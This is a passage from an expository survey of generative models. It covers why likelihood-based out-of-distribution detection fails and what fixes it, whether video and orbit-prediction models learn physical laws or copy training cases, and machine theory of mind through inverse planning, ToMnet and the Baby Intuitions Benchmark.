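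In the 2018 results, a Glow model trained on house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new ones. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, uses 2.389 to encode the same house numbers, only 0.33 more. But CIFAR-10 pictures take 3.464 bits per dimension even with the model trained on them, 1.41 more than house numbers take with theirs. The greater simplicity of house numbers therefore affects the bit count about four times as much as using the wrong model does.

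That penalty is small because much of what an image model learns applies to any image, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. In images of clothing and digits, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black background pixels. Maps of each pixel's contribution to the likelihood showed that the background contributed most. Digits score higher than clothing because they have more background.

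A model of bacterial DNA showed a similar effect. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which differs between groups of bacteria but is a poor guide to whether a sequence belongs to a known group. The model's AUROC for detecting new bacteria was 0.626.

### Errors in the model

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead attribute the failure to errors in the model. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If that is right, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them. The high densities that trained models assign to house numbers would then be estimation errors.

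The mistakes can be tiny. Suppose there are a million possible familiar pictures, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. A model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second:

- Each familiar picture now has probability 0.99/1,000,000, or 0.00000099.
- Each unfamiliar picture has probability 0.01/10,000, or 0.000001, which is slightly higher.
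- The average log-likelihood of familiar pictures falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

A generative model can give 100 unfamiliar pictures a high likelihood by moving only 0.01% of its total probability to them. It would then generate one of them once in 10,000 draws on average, and its score on familiar pictures would still be almost perfect. Training rewards a high likelihood on familiar data, so it does little to remove such errors.

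Zhang and colleagues also trained an image model to assign lower likelihoods to particular unfamiliar pictures, and its likelihoods for familiar ones stayed high. The network could therefore represent a better solution than the one ordinary training had found. They cite another experiment in which replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which focus on local patterns, improved detection of unfamiliar pictures even though the likelihoods of familiar ones fell.

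Their assumption that the two kinds of picture never overlap can't be tested, as they admit, but it is hard to doubt for animals and house numbers. The other explanations are still useful. Simplicity and local patterns indicate which pictures the model will overrate, and the geometry of high-dimensional space explains why the error stays hidden. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) makes the last point precise. If one region has a million times the density of another but a billionth of the volume, it holds a thousandth of the probability. This can happen around data that vary in only a few directions, so the paper's detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in near the input.

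### Would a perfect density be enough?

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even an exact probability density does not identify anomalies, because density depends on how one describes the input. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are evenly distributed between 1 and 3 cm. All the squares have the same density when described by side length, but the smallest have three times the density of the largest when described by area. A suitable change of description can rank inputs by density in almost any order.

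Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero however the inputs are described, so an impossible input can never have a higher density than a possible one. This answers the objection for a picture of a house number among pictures of animals, but not for inputs that are merely rare, such as an unusual breed of dog. Real image models also give every picture a positive density, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

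When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a model that fits the familiar data less well can detect unfamiliar inputs better. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained Glow as the true source of the data, so they knew its density exactly, and trained a second Glow on samples from it. The true density distinguished these samples from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.96, and the imperfect copy reached 0.98. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also describes a model with one bell curve per class whose detection improved steadily as its fit to the familiar data was made worse.

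The likelihood p(x) measures how probable an input is among familiar inputs, but not how probable it is among unfamiliar ones. Imagine a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a two-headed coin, because that coin produces the sequence every time. If q(x) is the probability of x among unfamiliar inputs, the best possible test ranks inputs by the ratio p(x)/q(x). *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood alone is the optimal score if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, but images of house numbers are very far from uniform.

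Zhang and colleagues prove that for every test of single inputs, there are some kinds of unfamiliar input it detects no better than guessing would. A useful test therefore requires some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues compute q(x) with a second model, called the background model. They train it on copies of the familiar data with a fraction of the pixels or letters, typically 10% to 20%, replaced at random. The replacements destroy the shape of a shirt but preserve general statistics such as the amount of background. Suppose both models give a black background pixel a probability of 0.9, while the main model gives a pixel on the shirt's collar 0.6 and the background model gives it 0.2. The background pixel multiplies the ratio by 1 and the collar pixel multiplies it by 3, so only the collar pixel counts as evidence that the picture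 is familiar.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing and digits, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. On bacterial DNA, the most realistic of the three tests, it raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, which was still higher than the 0.697 achieved by the best discriminative method, a modified confidence score. Ren and colleagues used other unfamiliar data to help choose their settings, so the detector was tuned with some information about novel inputs. For example, they used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 to prepare for a test on bacteria discovered later.

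Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a repair. The coin example supports this view, but the principle guarantees good results only when the background model resembles the inputs that arrive.

When a generative classifier compares labels, the background they share cancels in the same way, so the model can classify well even if its p(x) is useless for detecting novelty.

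### Modelling a classifier's features

Another remedy is to model features that are more meaningful than pixels. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) recorded the features that discriminative networks trained on CIFAR-100 compute just before their final layer. They fitted a mixture of 1,000 bell curves to the features of the training pictures. A new picture counts as unfamiliar if its features have a low likelihood under this mixture.

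The table gives AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar picture. The two classifiers, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, have accuracies of about 73% and 80%. "Confidence" is the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen label, after a standard correction.

| Method | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet photographs | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of pixels | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| DenseNet, confidence | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
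| DenseNet, likelihood of features | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wide ResNet, confidence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Wide ResNet, likelihood of features | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Modelling features worked far better than modelling pixels on images of house numbers and clothing. The gain over simply using the classifier's confidence was large for DenseNet but only one to three points for Wide ResNet, the more accurate classifier. The method also picked out familiar pictures that the classifier was likely to get wrong, because their features tended to have low likelihoods too. The simple mixture did better on that task than more flexible generative models of the same features.

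A detector built on a supervised classifier inherits the classifier's blind spots. *Position*, a paper on using such classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs, points out that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane, because the features it has learned may not set the aeroplane apart from cats and dogs.

### Diffusion models

Likelihood alone is still an unreliable test of familiarity, even with better image generators. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that researchers can calculate exact likelihoods for some diffusion models, but that these have the same weakness. Most recent detectors use other measurements from the model. A common one is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to a picture, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The error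 should be smallest for familiar pictures.

This method can also fail, as Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove for a simple case in *DUO*. In a one-dimensional version, suppose familiar inputs are always −1 or +1, and an unfamiliar input is 0. With noise of standard deviation 2, the model usually can't tell which familiar value it started from, so its best guess is a compromise near 0. The average squared error is then about 0.80 for familiar inputs and only 0.17 for the unfamiliar one. With little noise, the model can recognise −1 and +1, and the error is lower for familiar inputs.

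Near 0, however, a small change to the input shifts the guess noticeably towards −1 or +1. DUO therefore combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues compared it with other detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. The table gives AUROC, with the familiar dataset named first.

| Method | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, celebrity faces |
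|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.484 |
| Diffusion likelihood, corrected for image complexity | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.466 |
| Typicality test, without a diffusion model | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.464 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.496 |
| EigenScore, the best earlier method | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.427 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 |

On the pair of datasets that started the debate, DUO ranks the two pictures correctly almost every time. It needs no unfamiliar examples for tuning and takes 0.28 seconds per picture, against 9.48 for EigenScore. But it is barely better than guessing when the familiar data are CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar pictures are faces. Another detector, DiffPath, scores 0.887 on that pair. When the familiar data are house numbers and the unfamiliar pictures are faces, however, DiffPath scores only 0.328, while DUO scores 0.996. An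 engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't tell in advance which of the two to trust.

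## Do models that predict events learn the laws behind them?

A generative model can predict how events unfold, for example by continuing a video from its first frames. But accurate prediction doesn't require knowing why things happen. An astronomer who has recorded a planet's circular orbit for years can predict its next position by continuing the circle. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the planet would be moving at exactly escape speed and would never return. Newton's law of gravity would still predict its path, but continuing the circle would not. A world model, meaning a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, could rely on either the familiar pattern or the underlying law, and its accuracy on ordinary orbits would not show which.

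### Four kinds of question about a collision

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, tested these abilities separately with 20,000 computer-generated videos. Each shows cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a table for five seconds, and comes with four types of question:

- Descriptive: how many metal objects are moving when the video ends?
- Explanatory: which objects or events are responsible for a given collision?
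- Predictive: which of two events will happen after the video ends?
- Counterfactual: what would happen without the grey object?

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. To get a question right, a system has to judge every option correctly, except on descriptive questions, which have one-word answers. The 2026 results come from *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 of the videos and left out descriptive questions.

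| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| MAC (2019) | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| NS-DR (2019) | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | – | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | – | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| ATW, using Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | – | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

MAC, a network designed for multi-step questions about images, treated each question as a choice among given answers, which is the discriminative style. It did well on descriptive questions but was close to random on explanatory and counterfactual ones, and worse than random on predictive ones. NS-DR, which Yi and colleagues built for comparison, did far better on those last three types. It includes a network that learns how the objects move and simulates events the video doesn't show, but it also learned from labelled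 object outlines, which MAC did not have. When Yi and colleagues gave MAC information about the objects, its predictive score rose to 42.9%, so the simulation explains only part of the difference.

That early gap has narrowed. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, beats NS-DR on predictive and counterfactual questions, although it saw only eight frames of each video. Counterfactual questions are still the hardest for it, partly because they have more options. But even when each option is scored separately, so that guessing gives 50%, it scores lower on counterfactual questions (76.7%) than on predictive ones (90.7%).

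A system can answer explanatory questions just by keeping a record of which objects collided, because one collision counts as responsible for another if a chain of collisions in the video connects them. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) raised NS-DR's explanatory score to 99.68% without simulating any physics, and *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) uses these questions to test perception. Counterfactual questions are a better test of whether a system has learned how objects behave, because the video doesn't show the answer.

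ATW, the system of Zeng and colleagues, answers counterfactual questions by experiment:

1. A language model that can view video picks out the relevant objects and tracks them.
2. It chooses a type of physical model for each object, such as a rigid or a soft body, and adjusts the settings until a simulation matches the video.
3. It removes an object from the simulation, or makes whatever change the question describes, and runs it again.
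4. It reads the answer from the simulated collisions.

This raised Gemini 3 Flash's counterfactual score from 16.6% to 75.2%. The simulator already contained the laws of motion, so the result shows how useful they are to a system that has them but doesn't test whether a network can learn them from video. The method also depends on choosing the right physical model. On a second benchmark, with fluids, cloth and other materials, ATW did better than GPT-5.5 overall but 6.5 points worse on counterfactual questions.

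### Balls outside the training range

Researchers need to know exactly which videos a model was trained on to test whether it can learn a law from them. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program then measured each ball's speed in the generated video and compared it with the correct speed.

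The training videos showed objects with speeds from 1 to 4 units and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. For new videos within these ranges, more data and larger models reduced the error. For objects moving at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a model with 310 million parameters trained on three million videos. The measuring program itself has an error of 0.010, so 0.012 is close to the lowest error it could measure.

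Kang and colleagues also tested speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, and balls smaller or larger than any in training. The larger model, trained on three million videos, had an average error of 0.427, about 36 times its error within the training range. Larger models and more data did not reduce this error.

One explanation is that the training videos fit both the law of inertia, by which the ball keeps its speed, and a copying rule, by which the ball moves as it does in the most similar training video. With 1,000 training speeds evenly spaced from 1 to 4, the copying rule has an error of at most 0.0015 within that range, and more videos reduce the error further. But it predicts a speed of 4 for a ball moving at 6, however many videos in that range are added.

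Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which four objects, chosen from a set of eight, fell and collided. Of the 70 possible combinations, they kept ten for testing and trained models on up to 60 others. Ten people judged whether each generated video looked physically wrong.

| Model parameters | Combinations in training | Looked wrong, familiar combinations | Looked wrong, new combinations |
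|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

More varied data and larger models clearly help here. But this test is easier to pass than the speed measurements, because the judges gave their first impression of whether a video looked plausible, and a video can look plausible even if its speeds are wrong.

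### What the models copy

Kang and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying by leaving gaps in the training data. They trained a model only on slow balls (1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). When the first frames showed a ball of medium speed, the model tended to make it speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the training groups. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Similarly, in collisions, the error was small for missing combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for combinations outside the region those examples covered.

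In another test, all the training balls moved quickly to the right. When given a slow ball, the model made it move too fast. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, with balls moving left, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model matched the slow ball to a mirrored video. If so, "most similar" can't mean closest in velocity, because a ball moving right at 1 unit is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

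Kang and colleagues then tested which features the models use to match a new video to their training examples. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it the first frames of a video of a blue ball. In all 1,400 test cases, blue balls turned into blue squares and red squares into red balls, so the model matched on colour rather than shape. Comparisons of other pairs of features showed that the models preserved colour most, then size, then velocity, and shape least. The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the network that compresses the videos.

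The model probably changed the shape rather than the colour because that alters fewer pixels. Recolouring a ball of radius r changes its whole area, 3.14r², while turning it into a square of the same width only fills in the corners, which cover 0.86r². A blue square is therefore closer to a blue ball, pixel by pixel, than a red ball is. When Kang and colleagues used rings instead of squares, so that changing the shape affected many more pixels, the model sometimes changed the shape and sometimes the colour.

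The order is a tendency. The models followed it strictly when the training data contained only extreme values, such as very small red balls and very large blue ones. With a continuous range of sizes, they usually preserved both colour and size, with only slight shifts. A model that had seen two balls collide, and separately a ball bounce off a wall, could also correctly show a collision followed by a bounce. But when none of the bouncing examples included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

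These models are tiny compared with commercial video generators, and the scenes they model contain little besides coloured shapes. Kang and colleagues also took Stable Video Diffusion, a public model trained on internet video, and trained it further on balls moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.05 inside the training range and 0.91 outside it, both higher than for a model trained from scratch. Earlier training on real video therefore did not give this model a usable form of the law of inertia. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, cites the copying result as a limit on using video models for tasks new to a robot.

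### Orbits without gravity

Kang and colleagues' models failed at prediction once the speeds changed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted very accurately. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, given at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

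To find out whether the model used Newton's mechanics, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe. Its premise is that a learner's assumptions become visible when it has to generalise from a few examples. A simpler case from the same paper shows how it works. A counter moves along a line of five squares, starting on square 1. A sequence model reads the moves, such as "right, right, left" or "right, stay, stay", both of which end on square 2. The probe then has five steps:

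1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final square.
3. Have it predict the labels of other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check whether sequences that end on the same square get the same label every time, and whether sequences that end on different squares often get different ones.

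A model that keeps track of the square passes both checks, while one that relies on the order of the moves fails the first. The transformer predicted only legal next moves, but it scored 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

For orbits, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to predict 100 simple functions of this state, again from few examples. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems.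 One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance.

The force test has a weakness: a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a star, so nobody could calculate the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values for each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals the masses, and the formula was still wrong. The broader conclusion therefore holds for this model, though the strange formulas probably make it look as if the model had learned less than it did.

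Vafa and colleagues' results on the board game Othello also suggest partial knowledge. A transformer trained to predict moves often confused different boards that allow the same next moves. Its task requires only enough information about the board to tell which moves are legal. But this training still helped when the researchers then trained the model to tell which player had more pieces. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training.

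Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the missing force values badly. Newton's law surely appears many times in the training data of all three, so knowing a law is not enough if a system doesn't recognise where it applies. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

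### A different design finds the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, initially random. The codes for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, so it could not measure distance accurately enough to discover a force that depends on distance.

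They gave the network ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. To get from Kepler to Newton, they restricted the network to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

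next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

It is hard to fit an ellipse to two neighbouring points, but two points are enough for this formula if the network can compute the acceleration, which gravity determines. When the network was given a short history, its internal activity came to represent the gravitational force, but with a long history it kept fitting ellipses.

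This experiment shows that a transformer trained on prediction can learn a force law. It also shows that ordinary accuracy reveals little about what a model has learned, since both the ellipse and the force predict the orbits. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they chose the restriction. Researchers who don't know the law would have to guess which restrictions help. The task was also simpler, because each orbit had one planet and the central body always had the same mass, so the network never had to infer that mass.

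### Current video models

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) is the most direct recent test of commercial and open video generators. Gao, Liu and colleagues gave eight models a starting picture and a description of an experiment, and measured what happened in the generated videos. The 40 tasks cover mechanics, light, fluids, heat, electricity and magnetism.

Most measurements are ratios, so they don't require knowing the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed. Each video gets a score from 0 to 100, with up to 15 points for coherence, such as objects not vanishing, and up to 85 for physics. A video that is too incoherent gets no physics points. The table gives some of the results.

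| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Range of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1–99.0 |
| Repulsion of charged spheres | 98.3 | 97.2 | 10.9–15.0 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0–95.8 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 18.0–34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 5.0–17.1 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0–15.0 |
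| The same, with a stone in the ice | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–8.8 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 18.8–42.5 |

Free fall is the most revealing of these tasks because falling objects must be common in any large collection of videos. The distance fallen should grow with the square of the time (1, 4, 9 at equal intervals), even in slow motion. Every video passed the coherence check, so something recognisable fell, but the average score was 26.6, and at least 12 of those points were for coherence.

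The two ice tasks suggest how a model can predict an event correctly without having learned the law behind it. When plain floating ice melts in fresh water, the water level stays the same, so a model can get the right result by not changing the level. If the ice contains a stone, the level falls. While the ice holds the stone up, the stone displaces its own weight of water, but once it sinks, it displaces only its own volume, which is less. Seedance did almost perfectly on the first task and got no physics points on the second. This failure might have other causes, such as not showing the melting properly, but one would not expect it from a model that had learned how floating works.

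Gao and colleagues tested their scoring method on 480 animations that obey physical laws, which scored 97.5 for physics on average. The scores are less certain for videos generated by models. When the researchers used the method to compare two videos of the same task, the result matched a human judge's in 52% of cases, while two human judges agreed with each other in 57%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the large differences between tasks are harder to dismiss.

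Other papers from 2026 report similar weaknesses. *Apple-π* finds that models do better when one law governs a scene than when several act in turn, because the result of one stage has to become the starting point of the next. *Physion-Eval* describes convincing flames and sunsets, but also a dropped plate that stays intact and a crushed object that partly recovers its shape. In an example from *VGI-Bench*, a laptop tilts up and the cup lying on its lid does not roll off. *World Models*, a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical laws, such as objects usually falling, but do not enforce the laws themselves.

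Even a correct video can leave it unclear whether the model has learned the laws behind the event. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has represented the forces on it, or just because the user described it as falling.

### Tasks that nobody trained for

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). Given a picture and an instruction, with no further training, the video model Veo 3 traced the edges of objects, removed backgrounds, completed symmetrical patterns and moved a dot through a maze. It also produced plausible videos of floating, burning and air resistance. Such a wide range of abilities would be surprising if a model could only copy its nearest training video.

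Progress was also fast. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. But success within ten attempts is a generous measure, because a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving a maze on each attempt would also score about 78%.

Wiedemer and colleagues judged the physics examples by eye, making 12 videos for each task, and left measurement to other benchmarks. A language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo receives it, which may explain part of the success. The researchers think the language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. For mazes and symmetry, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably find the answer from the picture.

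A model's training videos may contain examples similar to a task it was not trained for. Veo's developers did not train it specifically to separate objects from their background, but it did this better when the instructions specified a green background instead of a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because green screens are so common in video. Veo's ability to do such tasks is an achievement, since earlier systems needed special training for each one. But it could come from learning laws, from training on a very wide range of videos, or from both.

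### Telling a law from wide coverage

A test can distinguish a model that has learned a law from one that matches familiar cases only where the two would make different predictions. Suppose a model has seen objects fall only on Earth, and receives the first frames of a ball falling on the Moon, where gravity is six times weaker. Those frames contain enough information to work out the slower acceleration. A model that has learned how falling works would predict the rest of the fall at that acceleration, while one that matches familiar cases would drift towards the speed of a fall on Earth. Kang and colleagues' models drifted towards familiar speeds in this way when given balls of medium speed. The test works only if the training data contain no lunar footage. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, so Kang and colleagues trained their own.

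A learned law should also work in more than one task. A model that uses gravity to predict orbits should need few examples to predict forces, and should follow the same formula for every solar system. Vafa and colleagues' probe tests for this kind of transfer, so it is more informative than another test of orbit prediction. Interventions are informative too, since Richens and Everitt's theorem that a system has learned a causal model applies only if the system succeeds under a wide range of them.

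A program that copies past cases can still capture a law to some extent. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built a simple program that knew the masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. The formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The program judged similarity by the relevant physical quantities, while Kang and colleagues' models seem to have judged it largely by pixels. However, the program could not have predicted forces far outside the range of its examples.

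Some failures are weak evidence about whether a model has learned the laws behind events. Kang and colleagues describe a ball that is almost exactly as wide as a gap. Whether it passes through depends on a difference of about one pixel, so even a model with perfect knowledge of mechanics could get the answer wrong.

Wide coverage may be enough for many uses, because the models did well on cases that lay between their training examples. But the number of cases to cover grows quickly. If a robot's surroundings vary in six ways, such as lighting, camera angle and the weight of an object, and each has ten distinguishable values, there are a million combinations. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend adding more varied combinations to the training data, not just more videos. The *World Models* survey leaves open whether watching video can ever be sufficient, or whether a system must also act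 on the world and observe the results.

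## Can machines infer motives in situations they have not met?

A person's next move depends on what they want and believe, which can't be observed directly. Psychologists call the ability to infer such states theory of mind. A machine could predict people's actions by learning which movements usually follow which others. With inverse planning, it instead looks for goals that would make the observed movements sensible. This could work in new places because people often pursue familiar goals there, but only if the right goal is among those the machine tests and it has a roughly correct model of how people pursue that goal.

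### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). A planner starts with a goal and works out the actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to work out the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is a generative classifier whose inputs are actions and whose labels are goals.

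Suppose an agent steps left twice. A step left has probability 0.8 if the agent is pursuing goal A and 0.3 if it is pursuing goal B. Two such steps then have probability 0.64 under A and 0.09 under B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88.

The 0.8 and the 0.3 come from simulating the agent's planning. Most inverse planners assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × length), where length is that of the shortest route to the goal that starts with that action, and β measures how efficient the agent is. If A lies to the left, a route that starts with a step to the right is two steps longer, so the agent steps left with probability 0.8 if β = 0.69 and 0.98 if β = 2. If β = 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the goal.

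Suppose the agent may have no destination. Someone who is just wandering steps left half the time, so two steps left have probability 0.25. If A, B and wandering are equally likely beforehand, the probability of A falls to 0.64/0.98, or 0.65, even though the agent's actions are the same. A closed set of goals therefore misleads in the same way as a closed set of labels.

More evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose the agent steps left, then right, and repeats this ten times. Each left-right pair has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under goal B and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under goal A. Neither goal explains this behaviour well, but B fits each pair slightly better, so after 20 steps an observer who considers only A and B is 94% sure of B. An observer who also considers wandering gives wandering a probability of 84%.

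Inverse planning can handle beliefs the same way. If someone opens an empty fridge, the observer can compare "wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge" with "wants juice and thinks it is in the fridge", and with any other pairing of goal and belief.

### Learning to predict agents

An engineer who builds an inverse planner has to specify how agents choose their actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn how agents choose by observing them. ToMnet compresses records of an agent's past behaviour in small grid worlds into a few numbers that describe the agent's character. It combines these with a similar summary of what the agent has done so far in the current world to predict what the agent will do next. Training on many agents gives the network a prior for how agents generally behave, and the character numbers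 act like a posterior for one agent.

In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right or stay) with fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent had a single favourite action. In another, habits were much weaker. ToMnet learned to approximate the predictions of Bayes' rule for the population it was trained on. After an agent steps left once, Bayes' rule gives a second step left a probability of 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. A network trained only on agents with strong habits would therefore be far too confident about an agent with weak habits. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on a mixture of populations, it learned to infer from an agent's behaviour which population the agent came from.

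Later experiments used agents that planned routes or had learned by trial and error. Some could see only part of their surroundings, and ToMnet learned that such agents may act on false beliefs, although nobody had programmed this into it. A learned predictor can therefore acquire something like a concept of belief. Its prior comes from the agents in its training data, while an inverse planner's prior comes from its engineer, and either can be wrong about a new kind of agent.

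### A test based on infants

Babies expect others to have preferences and to move efficiently towards what they want. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns the experiments behind this finding into a test for machines. A program receives eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, then a ninth with either an expected or an unexpected ending. It should rate the unexpected ending as more surprising, and guessing scores 50%.

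In the preference task, the shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and that object is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the shape goes to its usual object in the new place. In the unexpected ending, it takes its usual route and arrives at the other object. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier videos, so a program that compares only appearances gets the answer wrong.

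The 28,000 training episodes present the elements of the test separately. In some, a shape travels to a single distant object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. The test requires a program to combine what it learned from both and predict which of two distant objects the shape will travel to.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks inspired by ToMnet. Two predicted the shape's next action, and one predicted the next video frame. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues later tested an inverse planner on the same tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

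| What the program should expect | Three neural networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3–48.3 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have different preferences | 48.2–50.3 | 99.2 |
| An agent may settle for another object if its favourite is out of reach | 74.0–81.6 | 99.7 |
| Agents take efficient routes (all tests) | 82.5–88.8 | 96.0 |
| An agent that was inefficient before may be so again | 50.1–73.8 | 96.6 |
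| Agents fetch a key only if they need it (all tests) | 67.0–79.9 | 98.5 |
| The same, when a barrier sometimes blocks the object | 47.1–62.9 | 99.7 |

The score of 26.3% is well below guessing, so that network was systematically wrong. It had learned to predict that the agent preferred a place, a shortcut that fails when the objects move. The other two networks usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. All three did well on most of the efficiency tests because they could find short routes, but the two that usually predicted the nearer object also predicted short routes for agents that had been taking pointless detours.

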